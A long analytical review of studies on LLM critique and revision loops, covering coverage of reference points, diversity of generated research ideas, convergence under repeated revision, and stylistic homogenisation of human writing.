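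An LLM judge rated WikiREVIEW's English articles only slightly higher for breadth than those of OmniThink, the strongest earlier system. With GPT-4o, the scores were 4.54 and 4.50 out of 5, and with the other three models the difference was between 0.01 and 0.03. Relevance and organisation improved more, by 0.25 and 0.19 with GPT-4o. Three graduate students who compared 20 pairs of articles saw a larger difference in breadth (5.7 against 5.2 out of 7), but they too saw a bigger difference in relevance (5.8 against 5.1).

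When Zhang and colleagues removed the whole review step, all four quality scores, including breadth, fell below OmniThink's. The review therefore helped, but the researchers did not remove one critic at a time or try a single general critic. Their results therefore don't show that three perspectives were better than one, or better than a second attempt with no critic.

Zhang and colleagues also designed the review to remove repetition between chapters, which models often write separately. They give an example of a repetitive OmniThink article but don't measure redundancy, so the better scores for organisation are only indirect evidence that repetition fell. The students approved of about 85 per cent of the revised sentences and saw no significant difference in the rest. This is reassuring about the edits but doesn't show whether the article still lacked topics.

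### Which roles add points?

Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, measured coverage more directly and tested different combinations of roles. Their system lists the limitations of a machine-learning paper. An "extractor" collects the limitations the authors state, an "analyser" looks for unstated flaws in the method, a "reviewer" writes objections a peer reviewer might raise, and a "citation agent" draws on related papers. A "master" agent merges their lists.

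The reference list for each paper combined the limitations its authors stated, usually 6 or 7, with 10 to 12 from its published peer reviews. An LLM judge compared every generated limitation with every reference limitation, and a reference limitation counted as covered if at least one generated limitation matched it. On a sample of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with one human annotator on 98 per cent and with another on 95 per cent. The table gives the average coverage with GPT-4o mini.

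| Roles | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None (one plain prompt) | 49.4% |
| Extractor | 43.4% |
| Extractor, analyser | 30.8% |
| Extractor, analyser, reviewer | 57.9% |
| Extractor, analyser, reviewer, citation agent | 64.9% |
| Methodology, assumptions, data | 40.0% |
| Experiments, clarity, impact | 38.6% |

Adding the analyser lowered coverage by almost 13 points, which could not happen if the merge step kept every point. The extractor on its own had no merge step. The master was prompted to prioritise limitations the authors had stated and to include others only if they added value, so it may have discarded much of the analyser's work.

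The reviewer role then raised coverage by 27 points. Most of the reference list came from peer reviews, so a role that imitates a peer reviewer had a built-in advantage. A different third perspective might not have helped as much.

The narrow roles in the last two rows did worse than the plain prompt. Experiments, clarity and impact are also the three specialities that D'Arcy and colleagues used in MARG, where the specialists together matched more human comments than a single agent did. Splitting the work by topic is evidently not enough to guarantee an improvement. Al Azher and colleagues think the narrow roles failed because many papers don't have the kinds of limitation those roles covered.

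The agents described so far only write lists and do not criticise drafts. Al Azher and colleagues also tested a critique round with a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, in which a judge scored each agent's list and agents with low scores rewrote theirs using the judge's comments. Coverage fell from 66.5 to 53.8 per cent, while the share of generated limitations that matched the reference list rose from 36.6 to 44.8 per cent. The model had improved existing points but lost others. A stronger model might avoid this, but the experiment shows that feedback can make a list more accurate and less complete.

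### New material and extra length

Part of the gain from using several perspectives comes from the new material they bring in. The citation agent raised GPT-4o mini's coverage by 7.1 points, and STORM's personas found many more sources. The citation agent could also read papers published after the one under review, which may openly discuss that paper's weaknesses, but a critic of a new draft has no later papers to read. Llama 3 8B did worse with the citation agent, so extra material helps only if the model can make sense of it.

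Besides retrieving new material, a reviser can raise coverage by preserving what the draft already covers. Chen, Li and colleagues had a separate model with web search revise each report, instead of the agent that wrote it. For OpenAI's agent, a coverage loss of 3.7 points became a gain of 5.1, and for another agent, DR Tulu, a gain of 0.6 became 5.8. The original agents could already search the web, but the new reviser damaged only about 10 per cent of the criteria already covered, compared with 25 to 30 per cent when the original agents revised. Giving the original agents a step-by-step edit plan also produced gains, of 2.2 and 3.4 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from keeping what was already there. However, in the revised reports from OpenAI's agent, the share of cited claims that their sources supported was 30 points lower than in the first drafts.

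Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. The agent with the highest coverage in that study, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, wrote reports averaging about 9,450 tokens, while the others averaged about 4,500. The scores for WikiREVIEW and the limitations system do not adjust for length either. In the limitations study, a longer list has more chances to match a reference point and is not penalised for points that don't match. With the plain prompt, Llama 3 8B covered 62 per cent of the reference points and the more capable GPT-4o mini only 49 per cent, which suggests that the score depends on something besides insight. Reporting nugget density as well would help distinguish better coverage from padding.

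### Filling gaps and changing the frame

A critic can fill gaps in a text, such as a missing control or comparison, or it can try to change the question the text answers. Measuring coverage means assuming that the question is already the right one. If a critic of a proposal about street trees argues that home insulation would prevent more heat deaths, adding that idea won't raise the coverage score, because it isn't on a reference list about trees.

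In Fujimura's experiment, the critic did only the first. The research agents adopted 89 of its 119 points at least in part, but only 35 of the 119 were about the questions that the agents finally chose. Those points changed what each study compared or measured:

- A study of wetlands tested whether a new kind of satellite data helps to match sites with similar water patterns. After the critique, the central comparison became how much the data added to existing maps of terrain, surface water and drainage.
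- A study of tree cover had planned to judge its method by how smoothly the satellite measurements changed over time. It switched to counting false alarms and missed changes in years that the method had not yet seen.

These additions look valuable, but Fujimura did not score the proposals before and after the critique, so the experiment doesn't show how much more complete they became.

The rule against using the critic's rankings or new topics only partly explains why the choice of question never changed. An agent could still re-score its candidates after reading the critique, so a serious enough objection to the leading question could have changed the choice.

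The frame came from the instructions. During development, Fujimura's instructions first set the field as computer science, and in two successive runs the agent mostly proposed questions about computer systems. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems that open data could help with. In the next run, with the same model, 14 of 15 candidate questions were about societal problems, and the chosen study moved from computer caches to pollutants in drinking water. Other instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled test of the added sentence. But the change in topic was far larger than any change that followed from the critic's 119 points.

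## Does revision make a set of outputs more varied or more alike?

As the example about heat in cities showed, critics could make a set of outputs more varied or more alike. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 help show which happens, though they seem at first to disagree. Their results all concern diversity, because none of them measured coverage by checking a set of outputs against a reference list.

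### Critique rounds on lists of ideas

In the most direct test, Ueda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write research ideas on seven AI topics, such as factuality and coding, in batches of five. They ran 20 batches per topic under each of ten configurations, for a total of 7,000 ideas. For each configuration, they calculated the non-duplicate ratio of the 100 ideas on each topic and averaged it over the topics. The table shows this average and the number of model calls per batch, counting one for each draft, criticism and revision.

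| Configuration | Calls | Non-duplicate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 1 | 0.69 |
| One self-critique | 3 | 0.77 |
| Two critics in parallel | 4 | 0.78 |
| Three critics in parallel | 5 | 0.80 |
| Four critics in parallel | 6 | 0.79 |
| Two rounds | 5 | 0.80 |
| Three rounds | 7 | 0.85 |
| Four rounds | 9 | 0.86 |
| One round, specialist persona on the critic | 3 | 0.76 |
| One round, specialist persona on the writer and reviser | 3 | 0.81 |

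The filter removed 31 of every 100 ideas as near-duplicates without critique, and 14 after four rounds of critique. Three parallel critics produced the same proportion of near-duplicates as two successive rounds, using the same number of calls. Further rounds reduced that proportion, but adding a fourth parallel critic did not. The parallel critics all had the same persona and instructions, so this part of the experiment didn't test the effect of contrasting critics.

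Giving the critic a specialist persona, such as an expert in physics and AI, did not change diversity, but giving one to the writer and reviser raised the ratio from 0.77 to 0.81. This fits the idea that a persona affects variety most when it shapes the ideas, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from the writer and how much from the reviser.

Proposals ranked higher against the one-round baseline when the critic had the persona than when the writer and reviser had it. GPT-4 compared each configuration's proposals with the baseline's, and Ueda and colleagues measured the share of top-ranked proposals that came from the new configuration. An even split would give 0.50. With the persona on the critic, the share was 0.55 of the top 10, 0.54 of the top 20 and 0.52 of the top 40. With the persona on the writer and reviser, the shares were 0.45, 0.50 and 0.49.

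These differences are small. Over seven topics, 0.55 of the top 10 is about 38 or 39 of 70 places, compared with 35 for an even split. If each place were decided by a coin toss, a gap at least that large would occur about 40 per cent of the time. Ueda and colleagues give no error bars and acknowledge that the ranking depends on a single LLM judge, with no human raters.

The paper's abstract claims more than its tables show. It says more varied personas led to more diverse ideas, but the critic's persona had no such effect. It also says varied critics made the proposals more feasible, but nobody scored feasibility. GPT-4 only chose the better of two proposals. The recommended combination of three critics with two or three rounds was also not tested.

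### Why did the ratio rise?

The reviser received only the five ideas in its own batch, so it could not detect ideas repeated across batches.

The reviser may have replaced some weak ideas with new ones, or it may only have added the details that the critic asked for, which can be enough to get two versions of one idea past a duplicate filter. Ueda and colleagues don't report how many ideas the reviser replaced or how much longer the texts became, so either change could explain the higher ratio. They also didn't test rewriting without a critique, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

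Even if the gain is real, generating more first drafts would probably yield more distinct ideas for the same number of calls. Twenty batches with four critique rounds take 180 calls and yield about 86 distinct ideas. The same 180 calls could produce 900 first drafts. The first 100 would contain about 69 distinct ideas, so the other 800 would need to add only 17 to match the revised set. Adding that many seems very likely, since Si and colleagues got roughly 200 distinct ideas per topic from 4,000 drafts with a similar procedure. The drafts would be rougher, though, and someone would have to sort them.

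### Discussions among several agents

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion, but they studied discussion instead of critique rounds. Three agents, usually all running on DeepSeek-V3, discussed a machine-learning topic for four rounds. One of them then turned the discussion into a research proposal, so there was no draft to criticise until the end. For each setting, the researchers ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics, producing 1,000 proposals.

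The study compared five kinds of group and measured the Vendi score in two ways. The pooled score treats all 1,000 proposals as one set. The within-topic score is the average of the scores for each topic's 50 proposals. An LLM judge rated quality out of 10 on a sample of 60 proposals per group.

| Group | Pooled Vendi score | Within-topic Vendi score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students, no leader | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 |
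| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
| Senior researchers, no distinct roles | 5.57 | 3.09 | 7.95 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

In the main result, the students' pooled score for variety was 8.08, 74 per cent higher than the interdisciplinary experts' 4.65, while the experts led on quality by only 0.62 points. But the pooled score also counts differences between topics, such as robotics and optimisation. The within-topic score is a better guide to whether fifty people with the same question would get the same answer, and on that measure the students' lead shrinks to 25 per cent.

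The choice of score reverses some rankings. The leader-led group, for example, ranks above the senior researchers on the pooled score but below them within topics. The senior researchers' figure is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues report 3.09 in two experiments but their comparison with groups of mixed models implies 1.66. The lower figure is almost exactly the score they give elsewhere for GPT-5.1, so they may have used that score by mistake.

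The interdisciplinary result may have arisen because the same three experts discussed every topic, and the one who wrote the proposal had to fuse ideas from biology and medicine into it. Proposals about optimisation and robotics would then both drift towards biology. The titles are consistent with this explanation. The 924 titles from these groups used only 729 different words, with "clinical", "biological" and "multi-scale" among the most common, while the students' 632 titles used 958 different words. The explanation remains a conjecture because nobody tested experts whose fields changed with the topic.

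### Seniority, leaders and group size

Chen and colleagues argue that expertise reduces diversity only when it comes with authority. To check whether seniority alone reduces diversity, they ran groups with no leader and changed only the agents' described experience and the tone of their instructions. Senior agents were slightly more diverse than junior ones, with within-topic scores of 3.02 and 2.89 (p = 0.031). Tone made no significant difference. In another experiment, where every agent could read the whole discussion, the gap was much larger, with seniors scoring 3.13 and juniors 2.24. Being junior therefore doesn't explain the students' high score in the main comparison.

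The evidence against leaders is stronger. At all three settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, groups with a leader had lower within-topic scores than senior groups without one. The gap was 18 to 26 per cent.

The transcripts suggest that this happens because collaborators defer to the leader. In a session on neuroscience, the leader told one collaborator to discuss neuroimaging and the other to discuss limitations and ethics. Neither proposed another direction, and the final proposal was about neuroimaging for disorders of memory and decision-making. The students' proposals on neuroscience ranged from memory replay during rest to alternatives to the standard algorithm for training neural networks. A collaborator opened with a deferential phrase such as "Building on" in about 61 per cent of leader-led sessions, and opened by pushing back in fewer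 than 1 per cent.

However, authority doesn't explain why the interdisciplinary groups had the lowest scores on both measures. Their published prompts describe three experts from different fields, none of them in charge.

More than doubling the group size, from three agents to seven, raised the within-topic score by only 7 per cent, from 3.09 to 3.32, with gains in 17 of the 20 topics. Chen and colleagues also divide the score by the number of agents and report a fall from 1.03 to 0.47, which they treat as a loss of efficiency. That ratio is hard to interpret because the score measures how many distinct proposals there are across 50 sessions, and there is no reason to expect it to double when each session has twice as many agents.

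### Who reads what, and when

A common remedy for groupthink is the nominal group technique, in which people write down their ideas alone before any discussion. Chen and colleagues recommend it for agents. It made the early contributions to a discussion more varied, but not the final proposals. This table gives the within-topic scores for the final proposals.

| Group | Everyone reads everything from the start | Write alone first |
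|---|---|---|
| Seniors, DeepSeek-V3 | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| Students, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| Interdisciplinary experts, GPT-5.1 | 2.82 | 2.53 |

The seniors scored lower on all 20 topics when they wrote alone first, while the students showed no clear difference. The GPT-5.1 groups scored higher when they wrote alone first than in the study's standard discussion, where they scored only 1.66, but lower than when everyone read everything. The experiments therefore don't support a general rule that less communication produces more varied results.

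Variety within a session is also a poor guide to variety across sessions. As a discussion went on, the ideas in it spread further apart, even though the overall direction settled. A developer who read only one transcript could easily conclude that the system produces varied proposals, when the final proposals from 50 sessions might still be much alike.

Mixing models seems to help more than changing which agent reads what. When the three agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the students' within-topic Vendi score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 over the 20 topics. The interdisciplinary experts' score rose from 2.20 to 2.94 in a smaller test on five topics, where the students showed no gain. That test had only 25 sessions per topic, and smaller sets tend to have lower Vendi scores, so it probably understates the benefit.

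The five-way comparison shows that some discussions lead to more varied proposals than others. It has no group in which an agent works alone, so it does not show that discussion reduces variety compared with no discussion.

### What one critique round changes

Byun and colleagues isolated the effect of critique more carefully, using their system for explaining unexpected findings in biology. They took five opening hypotheses for each of four cases and reran every later step with zero, one or five rounds of critique. They did five runs per case at each setting, for a total of 60.

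An LLM judge compared matching hypotheses from two runs and decided whether they described the same mechanism. The divergence between two runs is the share of matching pairs that the judge called different. Runs with identical settings can also diverge, so Byun and colleagues subtracted that noise:

extra divergence = average divergence between runs with different numbers of rounds − average divergence between runs with the same number

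The first round of critique added 34.5 percentage points of divergence. The next four rounds together added 1.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.55). Two other judge models gave similar results.

Repeated runs never diverged without critique, but with one round of critique they diverged on 58 to 76 per cent of pairs, or 67 per cent on average. The noise term for the first comparison, between no critique and one round, is the average of 0 and 67, or about 33.5 points. Adding the 34.5 points of divergence above noise gives a total of about 68 per cent of pairs on which runs with one round differed from runs without critique.

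The revised hypotheses differed from one another about as much as they differed from the originals, which suggests that critique sent the runs in different directions rather than reliably steering them towards the same better explanation. The proposer's concessions may explain this. A judge split the criticisms into 332 demands and found that the proposer conceded 61 per cent of them by withdrawing, correcting or weakening the claim.

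More rounds didn't make the hypotheses more varied. Repeated runs diverged on about 66 per cent of pairs with five rounds, almost the same as with one.

### Why divergence is not coverage

Revision can make two runs diverge completely while reducing the number of different explanations they cover. Suppose a finding has six plausible explanations, and two runs both start with explanations 1, 2 and 3. Their divergence is zero, and together they cover 3 of the 6. After critique, one run has explanations 1, 2 and 1, and the other has 2, 1 and 2. The runs now differ at every position, so their divergence is 100 per cent, but together they cover only 2 of the 6.

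Divergence also increases when a good explanation is replaced by a bad one. Byun and colleagues had no experimental results to check against, so they could not tell whether critique made the hypotheses more accurate. The extra divergence might include valuable new explanations, but we can't tell how many from this experiment.

The fixed starting point also limits what the result shows. If twenty people begin with identical hypotheses, almost any change will make their results more varied. In practice, they would usually start from different drafts, and critique might make those drafts more varied or more alike.

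### Iteration without a separate critic

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* which parts of an idea-generating system improve its ideas. Their system, the Creative AI Researcher, first extracts problems, methods and results from up to 20 papers and links them in a graph. An agent then develops a proposal over several rounds using four permitted moves, or "operators", such as connecting two unrelated concepts through a new one.

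For each of 40 scientific keywords, the full system and versions without some of its parts each wrote five ideas. Three LLM judges rated how distinct the ideas in each set of five were on a ten-point scale.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no literature | 6.15 | 7.94 |
| Literature, one step | 8.19 | 9.05 |
| Literature, several free-form rounds | 8.21 | 8.87 |
| Full system with operators | 8.28 | 8.80 |

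Several rounds of development left the ideas about as distinct as a single step did. The differences among the three versions with literature are close to the standard errors, and no test against the full system showed a significant difference in distinctness. Distinctness increased more between the plain prompt and the versions with literature. Their prompts also differed in other ways, so the increase doesn't prove that reading papers made the ideas more varied, but it fits the earlier evidence that new material adds more variety to a system's output than extra comments do.

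Yu and colleagues also measured novelty by comparing each idea with related papers. The full system scored 0.40 points higher than the one-step version with GPT-5.4 and 0.36 points higher with GLM-5.2. Compared with the free-form version, it scored 0.02 points lower with GPT-5.4 and 0.37 points higher with GLM-5.2. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With GPT-5.4, the free-form version cost about 19 cents per idea and the one-step version about 12 cents.

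This result shows that extra rounds don't automatically make a set more varied. But one agent iterated alone, without a separate critic, so outside comments might still help.

### Original ideas and feasible ideas

Variety is less useful if it comes from ideas that nobody can carry out. Yu and colleagues compared their system with four others, and none of the five was both the most original and the most feasible. With GPT-5.4, the most original system scored 7.16 for originality and 4.37 for feasibility, while the most feasible scored 4.69 for originality and 7.90 for feasibility. Their own system fell between them, at 6.75 and 4.97.

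Human ratings show the same pattern. Experts who rated proposals for Si and colleagues tended to find the more novel ones less feasible. The kind of project proposed may partly explain this. In a sample of 119 ideas, the system with the most feasible ideas mostly proposed studies and datasets, while the system with the boldest prompt proposed only new methods.

Feasibility scores also may not reliably predict results. Judges rated the Creative AI Researcher's ideas as less feasible than those of The AI Scientist-v2. When Yu and colleagues had the same program carry out ideas from both systems on eight machine-learning tasks, the Creative AI Researcher won 75 per cent of its comparisons with all the competing systems, and The AI Scientist-v2 won 56 per cent of its own. The judges had rated different ideas, however, so the two results don't directly conflict.

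A set of ideas can be original without being varied, because a group can keep producing the same unusual idea. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the interdisciplinary experts' proposals scored highest for novelty (8.02) but were the least varied. The students' proposals scored only 6.48 for novelty but were the most varied in the pooled comparison. They also scored higher than the experts' proposals for workability (7.95 against 6.42).

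A critic that insists on feasibility might make ideas safer and less original. Ueda and colleagues' critic had to object to anything a student couldn't finish in two months, but they didn't score feasibility or originality. Yu and colleagues scored both, and the free-form rounds barely changed either score. They found a trade-off between the two when comparing systems with different prompts, so it is little evidence about the effect of revision.

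### Reconciling the results

None of these studies found that adding a critique round to separate drafts made the ideas more alike. The evidence that ideas become more alike comes from comparing different kinds of discussion, and it depends on the roles and the measure used. The studies also differ in almost every other respect.

| Study | Model | What it compares | Measure | Interaction | Merge step |
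|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ueda and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Drafts with and without revision | Embedding filter | Critic comments, reviser rewrites | Reviser receives all the comments and returns five ideas |
| Chen and colleagues | Mostly DeepSeek-V3 | Kinds of discussion | Vendi score from embeddings | Three agents talk | One agent turns the discussion into one proposal |
| Byun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Zero, one and five rounds from the same start | LLM judge with a rubric | Critic challenges, proposer replies | System consolidates the hypotheses |
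| Yu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 | One step and several rounds | Three LLM judges | One agent works alone | None |

**Model.** Ueda and colleagues used a small, older model, and nearly a third of its first drafts were near-duplicates. A model that repeats itself less has less to gain from revision. This could explain why Yu and colleagues found no benefit with newer models, but nobody has repeated the critique experiment on a current model. Chen and colleagues' student groups scored about the same with GPT-5.1 as with DeepSeek-V3.

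Byun and colleagues started from identical hypotheses, so variety between runs could only rise. Yu and colleagues' one-step ideas already scored between 8 and 9 for distinctness, which left little room for improvement. These starting points probably affected the results, but neither study tried a different one.

There is direct evidence that the choice of metric affects measured variety. Byun and colleagues' audit showed that embeddings can miss a change of mechanism, and Chen and colleagues' two Vendi scores rank the same groups differently. It's less certain that the metric explains why Ueda and colleagues saw gains after the first round and Byun and colleagues didn't. Later rounds may mostly add detail, and recounting the duplicates using one-sentence summaries of Ueda and colleagues' ideas would test this.

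Chen and colleagues found that having a leader lowered within-topic diversity. No study compared critique rounds with open discussion using the same model, topics and measure. Discussion may be more likely to reduce diversity, because agents who read one another can all follow the first idea raised. A critic that sees only one draft can't pass ideas between runs, but it could still make outputs more alike by asking for the same change in every run.

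The merge step may matter most, but none of the studies varied it on its own. Ueda and colleagues' reviser had to return as many ideas as it received. Chen and colleagues' writer had to compress a discussion into one proposal and refer to several of the other agents' points, which may favour points they could all agree on. In Byun and colleagues' runs without critique, the system still consolidated the hypotheses, and the results never diverged. Consolidation therefore didn't cause the divergence they saw after critique, but it could still have dropped an unusual hypothesis in the same way every time.

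## Do different texts grow alike when one model revises them?

When a model revises texts separately, no discussion spreads ideas between them, so they will grow alike only if the model or its prompt pushes them towards the same result. The evidence on whether this happens is about the diversity of a set of texts, not coverage.

### Revision as a repeated map

Suppose a model revises a text again and again with the same prompt. If V(t) is the text after t revisions and R is the revision step, then:

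V(t+1) = R(V(t))

An exact fixed point is a text that R leaves unchanged, so V(t+1) = V(t). This is a strict test, because a model may go on moving commas in a text that is otherwise finished. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, therefore also defined an approximate fixed point, based on the size of each edit:

Δ(t) = (fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn V(t) into V(t+1)) ÷ (length of the longer version)

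A text has approximately settled when two revisions in a row each have an edit size below 2 per cent and change the word count by less than 3 per cent.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each, without a critic. They prompted it to make the writing clearer and more concise while keeping all the technical content. They ran the experiment at the default sampling temperature and at temperature 0, which makes sampling nearly deterministic.

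| Temperature | Approximately settled | Revisions needed, on average | Reached an exact fixed point | Revisions needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100% | 2.42 | 94% | 4.66 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.38 | 100% | 2.60 |

At the default temperature, an exponential curve fits the average edit size closely (R² = 0.990):

Δ(t) ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The curve gives edit sizes of 6.6, 3.0, 1.6 and 1.1 per cent for the first four revisions. The curve's last term is a floor of 0.7 per cent, which represents small wording changes that continue indefinitely.

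The prompt probably explains part of this pattern. Its instructions to leave good sentences alone and avoid swapping in synonyms for no reason called for small edits. A critic that must find at least one fault in every round, like the one Ueda and colleagues used, might keep a text changing for longer.

### Settling is not the same as growing alike

Each abstract settled, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether different abstracts grew more alike. A set of texts keeps all its diversity if R leaves every text unchanged, and loses all of it if R turns every text into the same paragraph. Editing stops after at most one step in both cases, so edit size doesn't show whether the texts have grown alike.

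*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a mathematical model of the cases in between. At each step, author i's use of words, pᵢ, moves a fraction αᵢ of the way towards a target aᵢ:

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − αᵢ) × pᵢ(t) + αᵢ × aᵢ, where aᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) × rᵢ + λᵢ × q

Here rᵢ is specific to the author, q is the language model's use of words, and λᵢ is the weight on the model. Each author converges on a target that depends on λᵢ, because the distance to the target shrinks by the same factor at each step. If λᵢ is 0 for every author, each ends up at a personal target, and if it is 1, they all end up at q. If it is 0.6 for everyone, the final differences between authors are 40 per cent of the differences between their values of rᵢ.

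Revision can move texts in the same direction without making them more alike. Suppose two texts sit at 0 and 10 on a line. If revision moves both by 20, they end up at 20 and 30, still 10 apart. If it moves both halfway to 40, they end up at 20 and 25, only 5 apart. A study of homogenisation therefore has to compare the gaps between texts before and after revision.

### Essays revised by students and by models

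*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models revise the same drafts. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then computed embeddings for every version and plotted them in two dimensions.

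The students' revisions shifted the essays' meaning slightly and in many directions. The models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in the same direction, into a region of the plot that held no human-written essay. Each essay came with its own expert comments, which reduced the shift but did not eliminate it, so specific feedback from a critic may not be enough to prevent a common drift.

The models also replaced far more words than the students did. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the models, averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5-mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

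Lighter instructions reduced the shift only a little. The researchers tested five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it. Completing and expanding shifted the essays most, but minimal edits and grammar corrections also shifted them noticeably. When given the general instruction, models used 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives and 40 to 60 per cent fewer pronouns. When told to make minimal edits, they used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of each part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

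Some of the supposedly light edits changed the argument. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. When asked to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

These results are strong evidence that the essays shift in a common direction, but weaker evidence that they grow more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the revised essays as less diverse, but they rely mainly on plots rather than on a comparison of the distances between essays. The nearly parallel shifts fit either case in the example of two texts on a line, because texts that all move towards one distant target also travel in nearly the same direction.

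### Personal narratives

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, did measure the spread between texts, though mainly for style. He took 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. The prompts asked the model to improve the story, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

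He tracked 13 features of style, such as contractions, commas and first-person pronouns. With the "improve" prompt, all three models changed all 13 in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31 per cent, for example, while commas rose by 67 per cent. The table gives the average size of the change, in standard deviations.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, but preserve voice |
|---|---|---|---|
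| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the change by about a third. It limited what they added more than what they removed. The instruction cut the increases in word length and emotional language by about 55 per cent, but cut the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 per cent. It sometimes backfired. In one story, the narrator felt happy after helping a stranger, but Claude's version gave the narrator an "almost instinctive need" to see others doing well.

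The stories did become more alike in style. Across a wider set of 58 features, Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 78 per cent of them, with a median fall in variance of 26 per cent. Gemini's rewrites varied less on 74 per cent of the features, and GPT-5.4's on 60 per cent. The overall effect was smaller, as the average distance of Claude's rewrites from their centre fell by only 9 per cent.

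After revision, contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in recollections that were already formal, so both kinds of story moved towards the same intermediate rate.

van Nuenen also tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its original by style alone. It succeeded for 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 per cent by chance. This mostly shows how far the rewrites had moved from their originals, which is not the same as how close they had moved to one another.

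The variety of words within each story rose by about half even as the stories grew more alike. A diversity score for a single text can therefore rise while the set of texts becomes less diverse.

The rewrites kept most of the stories' content. The embedding similarity between a story and its rewrite averaged 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. The study is therefore good evidence that revision makes writing styles more alike, but it provides little evidence about whether people's stories, or research ideas, become more alike in content.

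### Student essays under three prompts

A larger study, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), found that the prompt can change whether essays become more alike, but only in some respects. GPT-5-mini revised 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college. One prompt simply asked it to improve the essay. A "structural" prompt asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments with rebuttals, and better links between paragraphs. A "delegative" prompt let the model rewrite the essay in its own way.

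GPT-5 then scored every essay from 1 to 5 on five features. The table shows how much the variance of the scores changed after revision, so a negative number means the essays became more alike on that feature.

| Feature | Improve | Structural | Delegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical links between sentences and paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
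| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

With the "improve" prompt, the essays' scores for logical links converged on about 4. The weakest third rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, and the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12. Few teachers would mind this, since it mostly means badly connected essays became well connected. The loss of original structure is more worrying. Scores for original structure fell from 2.86 to 2.05 among the 34 most original essays, and rose from 1.00 to 1.72 among the least original.

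The structural prompt made the essays differ more in depth of argument, while the other two prompts made them more alike. The logical links and the structure became more uniform under all three prompts. Inoshita and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and is not an intrinsic property of it.

The scores measure how much of a quality an essay has, not what it argues. The structural prompt asked for counterarguments in all 1,375 essays, and the model may have added the same one to hundreds of them. The score for viewpoints would not show this. GPT-5 may also give any competent prose a score of about 4 for logical links, which would exaggerate the convergence.

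### Programs that circle back

Repetition is easier to detect in programs, because a computer can check whether two are identical. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to change a short program that controlled an agent moving around a grid, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. The researchers accepted every valid change, good or bad, so any convergence had to come from the model and its prompt.

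They used 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the main model. For comparison, a conventional method replaced a random part of the program at each step. They counted the distinct programs and distinct "skeletons" in each chain. A skeleton keeps a program's structure but ignores details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

The random method produced about 270 distinct programs and 143 skeletons per chain, while the model's typical chain had only about 10 skeletons. The model produced fewer than 20 in 87 per cent of its chains, so more than 93 per cent of the steps in those chains returned to an earlier structure.

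Many chains fell into a cycle instead of stopping at a fixed point, often alternating between two programs (V(t+2) = V(t), but V(t+1) is different). Judged by edit size alone, the text would seem to be still developing, so a revision loop that checks for repetition should compare each draft with all the earlier ones.

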